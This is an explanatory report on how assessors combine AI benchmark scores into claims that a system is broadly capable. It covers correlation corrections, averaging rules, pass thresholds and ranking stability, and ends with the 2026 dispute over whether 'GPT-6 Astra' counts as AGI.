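Factor analysis works well on people because their abilities have the same structure from one generation to the next. The ADeLe Team, which developed the ADeLe rubrics, warns that the method needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and that AI meets neither condition. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three factors, and the team attributes the disagreement mainly to changing models and narrow collections of benchmarks. The team is promoting its own alternative, in which researchers define the abilities in advance, but its warning is sound whether or not that alternative is better.

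Correlations between test scores across past models partly reflect how developers chose to train those models. In the six-test example, if mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, about a third of mathematics scores forecast from the code score will be wrong by more than 6.5 points, even for models like those in the original group. If a developer spent a year training a model on mathematics alone, the error could be far larger, and an assessor who had dropped the mathematics test as redundant would not notice it.

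Correlations between some pairs of benchmarks have been stable so far. Sha and Zhao recalculated the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro in seven groups of models, divided by size, family or type, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97. But all seven groups came from the same leaderboard, and Sha and Zhao caution that two tests may measure distinct capabilities that current models happen to gain together. MATH and GPQA may have diverged in Krakauer's data. With the first component removed, they correlated at 0.92 in the earlier group of seven models and 0.13 in the later one, but results from such small samples are suggestive at best.

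Factor analysis also misses any ability that all models have or that none has, because it works only with differences between models. If every model in a study scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the memory test would have no variance, and its correlation with other tests would be undefined. An assessor counting factors would find none for memory until a developer built a model that could store new memories, and would then find a new factor even though the tests had not changed.

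## Ways to correct for overlap

An assessor who finds that several tests overlap can leave them alone, merge them, drop some of them or reduce their weights. Statisticians who rank countries have faced the same choice. In their 2008 handbook, the OECD and the Joint Research Centre explain that if two indicators rise and fall together and have weights of $w_1$ and $w_2$, the single dimension they measure has a weight of $w_1 + w_2$. Analysts have often responded by choosing only indicators with low correlations or by giving correlated ones less weight.

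According to the OECD handbook, different measures of the same thing nearly always correlate to some degree, so analysts need a rule of thumb for when a correlation becomes a "symptom of double counting". But the OECD also warns that it can be dangerous to change weights merely because two indicators look redundant. In an index of countries' readiness for e-business, for example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These could be two signs of one thing, or two separate steps in adopting technology that each deserve full weight. Analysts can't tell which from the correlation alone, so they also have to consider what each indicator measures and what the index is for.

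### Stated weight and actual influence

Equal weights do not give correlated indicators equal influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration. The dean standardises the three scores and averages them. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. To measure an indicator's influence, the researchers ask how much less the total would vary, on average, among people with the same score on that indicator. When the relationship is a straight line, this is the square of the indicator's correlation with the total $y$:

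$$S_i = r_{iy}^2$$

The result is 23% for publications and 66% for each of the other two. The figures can add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators share influence. A researcher on the staff could fairly complain that teaching has almost three times the influence of publications.

Indicators with unequal weights can also have nearly equal influence on an index. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% each for life expectancy and income. All four indicators were strongly correlated, and Paruolo and colleagues found that their influence ranged only from 78% to 84%. They describe weights in such cases as "little more than cosmetic".

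In the six-test example, equal weights give each of the three related tests an influence of 69% and each of the others 9%. But these figures describe how a group of systems ranks. When a single system is judged against a fixed pass mark, equal weights still mean that one point in memory makes up for exactly one point in writing code. Correcting the influence changes how much one score can make up for another. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the aim is to rank systems or to decide which abilities may make up for others.

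Sometimes no sensible set of weights gives each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for the weights that would be needed and applied it to five indices, four of which required at least one negative weight. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, found the same problem in the Resource Governance Index, which rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and mining. Its developers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of three other components, but reporting had 30% of the total influence and safeguards, one of the three, had 28%. Reaching the intended 40% and 20% would take a weight of 1.30 for reporting and −0.46 for safeguards, so a country would lose points by improving its safeguards.

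When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, almost all the weight went to reporting and the other three components got none. South Africa dropped 31 places. The researchers don't recommend applying such weights blindly, but use them to show developers how far an index is from its stated aims.

### Merging related tests

The simplest correction is to average the tests in each group and count each group once. In the six-test example, the two coding tests and mathematics form one group, with an average of 77.7. Reading, planning and memory are the other three groups. The mean of the four group scores is 51.9, and the system passes two of the four groups.

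Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, describe an early version from 1984. The European Communities wanted to compare the economic problems of regions using output per worker, output per head and unemployment. The two output measures were highly correlated, so the method merges them first. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are their standardised values and $r$ is their correlation, the merged indicator is

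$$X = \frac{X_1 + X_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

The method then combines $X$ with unemployment using the same formula. The denominator gives $X$ the same spread as a single standardised indicator. A plain average would have a smaller spread, because high and low scores partly cancel out, so it would have less influence than unemployment. In the dean's example, the method would give publications half the influence and split the other half between teaching and administration.

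Merging keeps all the evidence, so luck on any one test matters less. But it assumes that the tests in the group measure one ability in the system under test. A system that scored 95 on both coding tests and 40 on mathematics would have a group average of 76.7, which would hide its failure in mathematics.

### Dropping near-duplicates

An assessor can instead keep one test from each group, which saves money. Shi and colleagues did this when they picked 12 of 54 agent benchmarks. In the six-test example, keeping the coding test gives a mean of 52.5 and keeping the mathematics test gives 51.3, and the system passes two of four tests either way. But each group's score then depends on one result, which may be off by chance, and developers know which test to prepare for.

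Removing tests that correlate above a cut-off can also leave a different set depending on which test the assessor starts with. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, and test B correlates at 0.75 with both A and C, which correlate with each other at 0.5. An assessor who starts with B removes both A and C, but one who starts with A removes only B.

Dropping a nearly redundant test can still change which model ranks first. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, which nearly duplicates BBH, from the Hugging Face leaderboard, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. Of the 4,576 models, 1,477 moved by more than 100 places.

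Choosing the smaller set of benchmarks that best reproduces the original ranking is a good way to save money, but it corrects poorly for overlap because it preserves any double counting in that ranking. For example, the best set of four in Sha and Zhao's search included both BBH and MMLU-Pro.

A more formal criterion has the same limitation. Truong and Koyejo explain *positional proportionality*, which requires a subset $K$ of the full collection $N$ to satisfy

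$$\left|\frac{C(N,r,a)}{|N|} - \frac{C(K,r,a)}{|K|}\right| \le \epsilon$$

for every model $a$ and every rank $r$, where $C(S,r,a)$ is the number of tests in $S$ that place the model in the top $r$. If a coding specialist is in the top ten on half of a large collection because half the tests involve code, it must also be in the top ten on about half of the subset. The criterion makes the subset faithful to the full collection, including its imbalance.

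### Dividing weights by summed correlations

An assessor who doesn't want to draw group boundaries can calculate weights from the correlations. One simple formula divides each test's weight by the sum of its correlations with all the tests, including its correlation of 1 with itself:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sum_j r_{ij}}$$

Two identical tests each get a weight of one half, and a test unrelated to the rest keeps a weight of 1. In the six-test example, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 for each of the three related tests and 1 for each of the others. The related tests therefore have a combined weight of 3/2.8, or 1.07, and the mean falls to 52.4. The tests the system passes have a combined weight of 2.07 out of 4.07, or 50.9%.

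This also happens to give all six tests equal influence, at 25% each. But one point gained in memory now offsets 2.8 points lost in writing code, which the assessor may not have intended.

The formula works less well when every test correlates with every other, as AI benchmarks usually do. Suppose the pairs that had zero correlation now correlate at 0.3, perhaps because models trained with more compute do better on everything. The sum becomes 3.7 for each related test and 2.5 for each of the others. The related tests' share of the weight rises from 26% to 40%, although they overlap with one another as much as before. Paruolo and colleagues' solution for equal influence would give them 27%, but that method can produce negative weights.

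CRITIC, another established formula, subtracts each of a test's correlations with the other tests from one, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the test's spread. In the original six-test example, it gives the related tests 39% of the weight, so it corrects less. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a method for rating benchmarks themselves, uses CRITIC to combine its measures of their quality. With random noise added to the underlying scores, CRITIC's weights gave more stable rankings than equal weights did at most noise levels. Calculated weights are therefore not always fragile, but a stable ranking can still be based on the wrong groups.

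Changing the weights also can't supply information that the tests lack. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines panels of language models that judge text and tend to make the same mistakes. It tests several weighting methods, including weighting judges by accuracy and by the inverse of their correlations, and concludes that weighting could not overcome the shared errors. Similarly, changing the weights on six programming tests would not reveal whether a system can remember a conversation.

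### Crediting only what a test adds

Another approach gives a test credit only for the variation that the other tests can't predict. To find it, the assessor forecasts each test from the rest and measures how much variation remains:

$$w_i \propto 1 - R_i^2$$

Here $R_i^2$ is the share of the variation in test $i$ explained by a linear regression on the other tests. Becker and colleagues use the unexplained variation to separate an indicator's own influence from the influence it shares with other indicators. *A Community EcoHealth Index from EnviroAtlas Ecosystem Services Metrics*, which combines measures of the benefits people get from nature, also calculates weights from such regressions to avoid double counting.

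The formula overcorrects if applied literally. In the six-test example, the other tests predict 85% of the variation in each of the three programming tests, so each gets 0.15 of a vote. Together they get 0.44 votes, less than the reading test gets alone. If the three were exact copies, each would add nothing to the other two, and programming would not count toward the combined result at all.

An assessor can correct for overlap by adding tests one at a time and weighting each by how much it adds to those already counted. If writing code comes first, it gets a weight of 1, repairing code gets 0.19 and mathematics gets 0.15, for a total of 1.34. But the first test gets most of the group's weight, and the system's mean score varies from 53.4 to 54.4 depending on the order in which the tests are added.

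This method also favors unreliable tests. A test that models pass or fail at random correlates with no other test, so this method would give it full weight, as would dividing by summed correlations. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world and notes that noise can make a benchmark look unique. Before giving a test more weight for being different, an assessor should repeat it and check that it ranks models in much the same order each time.

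### Fixing groups in advance by content

Assessors can group tests by content instead of by correlation. They can do this before testing any model, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their ten dimensions. The earlier five-dimension version of the six-test example separates mathematics from the two coding tests. The mean is then 56.8, and the system passes in three of the five dimensions.

The table compares the corrections. The last column gives the passes as a share of the total weight.

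| Correction | Weight of coding and mathematics | Mean | Weighted passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60.5 | 66.7% |
| Merge the three related tests | 25% | 51.9 | 50.0% |
| Keep only writing code | 25% | 52.5 | 50.0% |
| Divide by summed correlations | 26% | 52.4 | 50.9% |
| CRITIC | 39% | 56.7 | 59.3% |
| Credit only what all other tests lack | 13% | 47.7 | 41.9% |
| Credit in order, writing code first | 31% | 54.4 | 53.9% |
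| Group by content, with mathematics separate | 40% | 56.8 | 60.0% |

The system's uncorrected mean of 60.5 is above the pass mark of 60, but its mean falls below the mark under every correction. If the system must instead pass more than half of the weighted tests, the corrections disagree. Merging the related tests turns its pass into a fail, while dividing by summed correlations leaves it just above half. It stays slightly above half at any correlation below 1, because the three related tests together then have more than one vote.

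The merged system would pass if the rule required at least half instead of more than half. An assessor should settle such details before seeing the scores, because a difference of 0.9 percentage points is weak evidence of how broad a system is.

### The case against correcting

Correlated abilities can still be distinct, and each may matter separately. A hospital may need an AI system that can both read scans and write letters to patients. Even if systems that are good at one are usually good at the other, the hospital needs both and has no reason to halve the weight it gives each. The same applies to a law that refers to "distinct tasks", if legislators meant the variety of work a model can do rather than the number of abilities that work depends on.

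This is a good reason to leave the weights unchanged when each measure was included because it matters in itself, but it is a weaker reason when the combined score is used to support a claim about how broad a system's abilities are.

Another objection is that correlations change with the sample of models, so a correction based on them would change too. Suppose an assessor combined only the leaderboard's MATH and MuSR tests and some unrelated ones, and divided each test's weight by its summed correlations. MATH and MuSR have a correlation of 0.5 on the full leaderboard, which would give the pair 1.3 votes. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 among 188 of the models, which would reduce each test's sum to 0.36 and give the pair 5.6 votes. Ignoring the minus sign would reduce the pair to 1.2 votes, but would treat two tests that tend to rank models in opposite orders as partial duplicates.

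Less extreme changes also matter. If an assessor in the six-test example used only leading models and the correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the weighted mean would rise from 52.4 to 54.8 and the weighted passes from 50.9% to 55.6%, even though the system's test results had not changed.

Adjustable weights also let interested parties influence the result. A developer could argue for a sample of models in which the tests it does best on are nearly uncorrelated, or publish many model variants that weaken the correlation between those tests. An assessor could try every correction in the table and choose the one that gives the verdict they prefer. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the leaderboard's six benchmarks, and 23 models came first under at least one set.

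*DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark of driving skills for AI models that process images and text, limits this freedom by calculating correlations once, after a first round of testing, and then freezing the weights. Results from later models can't change the weights, but the weights will become less accurate if those models have different patterns of strengths.

A regulator could replace the questions in each group every year while keeping the groups and their weights the same. Truong and Koyejo recommend drawing test questions at random and renewing them, because developers can learn to exploit a fixed set.

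Equal weights can be manipulated too. Without a correction, whoever chooses the tests can raise a system's score by adding tests to the average, even if the system has gained no new ability, as the earlier example of a third coding test showed. The objections to correcting for overlap are stronger against weights that an assessor recalculates for each verdict than against groups of tests fixed before testing.

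### Content or statistics

Grouping measures by content lets outsiders challenge the groups without a table of scores. A critic can argue, for example, that mathematics belongs with coding. The groups also don't change when a developer releases a new model, and the method works for abilities that no current model has, for which there are no useful correlations.

Category labels can suggest more variety than there is. Sha and Zhao grouped the function-calling benchmark's 20 categories by correlation. Six categories about making several calls to other software formed one group, and five about keeping track of a conversation formed another. If each category had equal weight, those two skills would have 11/20 of the total. Benchmark designers who want a model to look broadly capable could exploit this by dividing one skill into many categories.

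Plausible groupings, such as by developer, may also miss much of the overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, errors correlated at about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 on average for judges from different developers. The two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers. Giving each developer one vote would have removed little of the overlap.

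Grouping tests by how strongly their scores correlate catches overlap, but it can't distinguish one ability from several that improve together. A strict cut-off may leave obvious duplicates in separate groups, while a loose one may merge nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, so a cut-off of 0.7 would link more than half of all pairs, and chains of links could put most of the benchmarks in one group. An assessor who accepted that result would conclude that no set of existing tests can show that a model has a broad range of abilities.

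A sensible compromise is to fix the groups by content and use correlations to check them. *DriveHierarchy* takes a similar approach, giving three levels of driving skill 30%, 30% and 40% of the total and using correlations to divide each share among the tests at that level. Near-duplicates within a level then split a weight. The formula also penalises overlap with tests at other levels, but because each level's share is fixed, this penalty can only shift weight within a level. Two levels that measured the same skill would still keep their full combined share.

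Correlations between groups therefore need a separate check. When two groups correlate strongly, as coding and mathematics do in the six-test example, an assessor needs further evidence, such as a training experiment, to decide whether they are one ability. Without that evidence, the assessor should report both possible results. The system passes three of five groups if mathematics is separate from coding, and two of four if it is not. The claim that the system is competent in most areas therefore holds only if the two abilities are separate, which nobody has tested.

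### What a claim of breadth should disclose

The OECD handbook says index developers should document their weights and discuss whether to account for correlation and whether to let strengths offset weaknesses. Readers need somewhat more detail to check a claim that an AI system is broad.

An assessor's report should list each group of tests, the reason those tests belong together and the date when the assessor fixed the list. It should include the full table of correlations, because an average can hide a pair of near-duplicates. It should also identify the models behind the correlations, the number of separate families they come from, and any models the assessor left out, with the reasons.

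A report should state whether each gate is a screening gate or a requirement gate, and whether the same test also adds points to the total. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a system failed because it was weak overall or because it missed one minimum.

Finally, the report should repeat the verdict with each group left out. For the six-test example with the three related tests merged, the results are:

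| Group left out | Mean | Groups passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 2 of 4 |
| Coding and mathematics | 43.3 | 1 of 3 |
| Reading | 45.9 | 1 of 3 |
| Planning | 55.9 | 2 of 3 |
| Memory | 62.6 | 2 of 3 |

When the six tests are counted separately, the system passes with a mean of 60.5. That mean falls to 43.3 without coding and mathematics, so the pass depended on that one group. After the correction for overlap, the system fails, largely because of memory. If memory is left out, the system passes on both the mean and the count, so an assessor who calls it narrow should explain why memory belongs on the list.

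## Whether the choice of rule changes the verdict

The system in the six-test example passes on an ordinary mean and fails on a geometric one, but its scores are unusually uneven. If real models have more even scores, the choice of formula might hardly matter. The two studies for the Joint Research Centre tested this, on 15 and 33 models.

### Three averages for 15 models

Burden and colleagues combined the ADeLe levels of each of 15 models using an ordinary, a geometric and a harmonic mean. The table shows seven of the models.

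| Model | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The ordinary and harmonic means differ by 0.06 or less for 12 of the 15 models, and by 0.13 or 0.14 for the other three. All three means rank the models in the same order. Burden and colleagues tried 17 thresholds, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and a different mean would not have changed any model's classification at any of them. The choice of mean would change GPT-4o's classification only if a regulator set the threshold between 3.84 and 3.90.

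The means agree because each model's levels are close together. If $A$ is a model's ordinary mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its own scores, the harmonic mean is roughly

$$H \approx A - \frac{\sigma^2}{A}$$

as long as the scores don't vary too much. GPT-4o's gap of 0.06 implies a standard deviation of about 0.5, or 12% of its mean. In the six-test example the figure is 37%.

The scale is also part of the reason the rules agree. Under Burden and colleagues' proposed calibration, each level of ability would be ten times rarer among people than the one below. A model at levels 3 and 5 has an ordinary mean of 4 and a harmonic mean of 3.75. If an assessor instead applied the same two means to the rarity of each ability (one person in 1,000 and one in 100,000) and converted the results back to levels, the ordinary mean would be 4.7 and the harmonic mean 3.3.

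The choice of threshold affects the verdict much more than the choice of mean. Eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.5, four at 4 and only o1 at 4.5, whichever mean the assessor uses. Burden and colleagues favour a threshold around 4 and say it rightly includes GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's published mean is 3.90, so it would fail at 4, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family would pass.

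The verdict also depends on how many scales a model must pass. Burden and colleagues report that a small change in this number reclassifies several models, especially those with similar overall ability. GPT-4o must have been above 4 on at least one scale, because its three means would be closer together if none of its levels exceeded 4. It must also have been below 4 on at least one. With a pass mark of 4, it would therefore qualify if it needed only one pass and fail if it had to pass every scale.

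Burden and colleagues conclude that the ordinary mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest rule and gives nearly the same results as the others. This advice is sound for models with balanced profiles.

### Stable rankings, unstable verdicts

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their common score by altering the data and comparing the new ranking of models with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means 23 pairs switched order.

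| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two of the four benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10 of the 33 models removed | 0.99 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The last two figures are averages over 100 random selections. For errors of 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82. The second is probably correct, since only it corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs (48). Hobbhahn and colleagues call the tests preliminary but consider the method robust enough for practical use.

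Verdicts near the threshold can change even when the ranking is stable. With errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the combined score has an error of about 0.13. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o, the reference model, and Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above it. If the weights and threshold stayed fixed, Mistral Large would reach the threshold in about 35% of retests, and Qwen2.5-72B would fall below it in about 19%. At least one model other than GPT-4o would cross the threshold in about half of retests, even though the tau for errors of this size is 0.97.

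Removing a benchmark can have the same effect. If MMLU-Pro were removed and the other weights left unchanged, Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini would overtake GPT-4o. Without the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B would drop below GPT-4o. A developer whose model is near the line would have good reason to argue about which benchmarks belong in the set.

The stability of the ranking is also weak evidence of breadth, because overlapping tests would produce a stable ranking too. If all four benchmarks were copies of one another, removing one would leave the ranking unchanged. The next table gives the tau we would expect if scores were normally distributed, the tests had equal weights and every pair of tests had the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.59, the first component would account for 69% of the variation, as it did in this study.

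| Benchmarks removed | Observed | Expected with no correlation | Expected at 0.59 | Expected at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Two of four | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The more the tests overlap, the more robust the ranking looks. Four tests of unrelated abilities would do worst in this check, although an assessor would learn the most about breadth from them. Overlap also explains the results for removing models. Removing models changes only how the method standardises and weights the tests, and when tests overlap, very different weights can still produce similar rankings.

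A stable ranking is still useful for Hobbhahn and colleagues' purpose of comparing a model's overall level with that of the most advanced models.

### Four abilities or ten

The formula matters far more for the AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. GPT-5 scores 57%, but its score would be 0% under a geometric mean with no floor for zeros, because it scored zero for storing new memories.

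This difference comes mainly from which dimensions each paper includes. Burden and colleagues use four abilities that a model can show in text, and all four improve with size and training compute in the models they tested. Their longer list of 14 abilities includes memory, but they cut the list to four to reduce the work of testing. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory, vision and hearing, and a model can be very weak in these even if it reads and reasons well.

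GPT-5's published scores show how much the result can depend on a single dimension. The first row below uses only its four best dimensions. The second replaces one of these, general knowledge, with memory storage.

| Dimensions included | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Memory storage, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning | 68% | 0% | 0% |
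| All ten | 57% | 0% | 0% |

On the first list, changing the formula moves the score by at most two points. Replacing one dimension lowers the ordinary mean by 22.5 points, and the score can then be fairly good or zero, depending on the formula.

The same thing could happen under the protocol for GPAI models. Suppose a regulator added memory as a fifth dimension, and a model scored 3.9 in each of the original four and 0.5 in memory. Its ordinary, geometric and harmonic means would be 3.2, 2.6 and 1.7, so with a threshold of 3 it would qualify only under the ordinary mean. If it also scored 3.9 in the fifth dimension, all three means would stay at 3.9 and it would qualify under any of them.

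Both lists are defensible. An adult who couldn't form new memories would have a serious disability, so memory belongs in a comparison with people, but many of the tasks that matter under the AI Act don't need it. If an assessor tests only text-based abilities and finds that the formula makes no difference, this shows that the model is about equally good at those abilities, but not how it would do on the ones left out.

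### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. They therefore also gave no rule for combining measures, so nobody can check their evidence against one.

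Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines two rules. It requires autonomy, and it counts the kinds of work at which a system outperforms humans, though it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or money. Astra scored 59.3% on the agent benchmark Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate business processes with many steps. Neither score measures how often Astra outperformed a person, so they can't settle whether it meets the definition. OpenAI didn't formally claim to have achieved AGI in its launch materials.

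#### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a scientist known for scepticism about current AI, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Marcus proposed ten criteria and judged that Astra met only one or two.

Marcus does have an explicit counting rule, from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who is more optimistic about AI progress. Under their terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society describes the tasks as substantially different from one another, which should limit double counting.

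The wording doesn't specify whether one system must perform all eight tasks. If four systems could each do two different tasks, "AI systems" could do all eight, but none of the four would be broad. The AGI Society draws the same distinction for Astra. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but producing it can't count as one of Astra's abilities.

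The tasks also reflect two standards, because Marcus and Brundage took them from essays about criteria for AGI and for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. A system could match an ordinary adult at everything and still fail the tasks that require exceptional talent.

#### Three criteria, barely met

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reaches the opposite verdict with a shorter list. The research firm's definition, published in August 2025, names three capabilities: learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. Forrester judges that Astra exceeds the standard for tool-building, only just meets the one for learning, and is weakest at collaboration. It describes Astra as barely over the threshold for two of the three criteria.

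Forrester doesn't state a rule for combining the three. Its definition joins them with "and", which suggests a system must meet them all. The firm concludes that Astra meets its definition of "competent AGI", the first of four stages, but says current models manage the required collaboration "if unreliably". Whether that counts as a pass depends on how reliable a system has to be, and Forrester gives no figure.

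Forrester relies on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, as evidence for two of the criteria, learning and tool-building. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, and success at these games is much weaker evidence of two general capabilities than success at two unrelated kinds of work would be. Forrester also presents Astra's tools, a set of software libraries, alongside its score of 62.7% from the benchmark's standard setup. But *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains that Astra built these libraries in a separate setup called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code.

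Forrester's general definition requires a system to act "across domains", but its first stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system can therefore qualify as competent AGI without showing the generality that critics such as Marcus ask for.

#### One benchmark with two setups

ARC Prize tested Astra in two main setups. The standard setup is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize repeated the tests at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses to think.

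| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a pass mark of 60%, Astra would pass at every level of effort with the adapter but only at maximum effort in the standard setup. With a pass mark of 80%, the result would depend only on the setup. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of six equally weighted tests, switching between the best scores from the two setups would change the mean by 6.2 points.

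Both scores are valid, but the standard setup gives a fair comparison between developers, while the adapter shows what the model can do with features built for it. An assessor has to choose between them before applying any combination rule. The choice also affects which abilities the test measures, because in the standard setup the model itself has to select what to remember.

ARC Prize treats ARC-AGI-3 much like a requirement gate. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark in the standard setup, but has said since the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. "Any skill" makes this an "all" rule, so no single success could satisfy it. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim it is AGI.

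The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

#### Many tests side by side

The AGI Society compares Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human; a test of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs; benchmarks for AI agents; and the Marcus–Brundage tasks. The Society's table gives each test its own row, which makes it a kind of capability profile. The Society says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

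Several of the tests involve agents that explore an environment or use a computer, so anyone who counts the table's rows might count one skill several times. For two of the older tests, including Turing's, the table cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra.

An average can also hide what has changed. OpenAI reported gains for Astra on many specialised benchmarks, but Live Science reports that the model scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an aggregate of several tests, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

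#### Changing the rule and changing the list

Most of these verdicts would stay the same under a different rule. If Marcus is right that Astra meets only one or two of ten criteria, it fails whether the requirement is eight, five or three. By Forrester's scoring, Astra passes whether it must meet all three criteria or only two. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires full marks in every dimension, including memory storage. Forrester reports that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. If so, Astra could not reach 100% on that definition, however well it did in the other dimensions.

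Changing the list of criteria has a much larger effect than changing the rule. Even if two people agree about everything Astra has done, one who accepts Forrester's three criteria can call it AGI, and one who accepts Marcus's ten can't. The thresholds also differ. Forrester accepts supervised work within one domain and says several of Marcus's criteria describe superintelligence.

The choice of rule would change the verdict if an assessor kept Forrester's list but insisted on reliable collaboration. Astra would then fail one of the three criteria, so it would still count as AGI under a rule requiring two passes, but not under one requiring all three.
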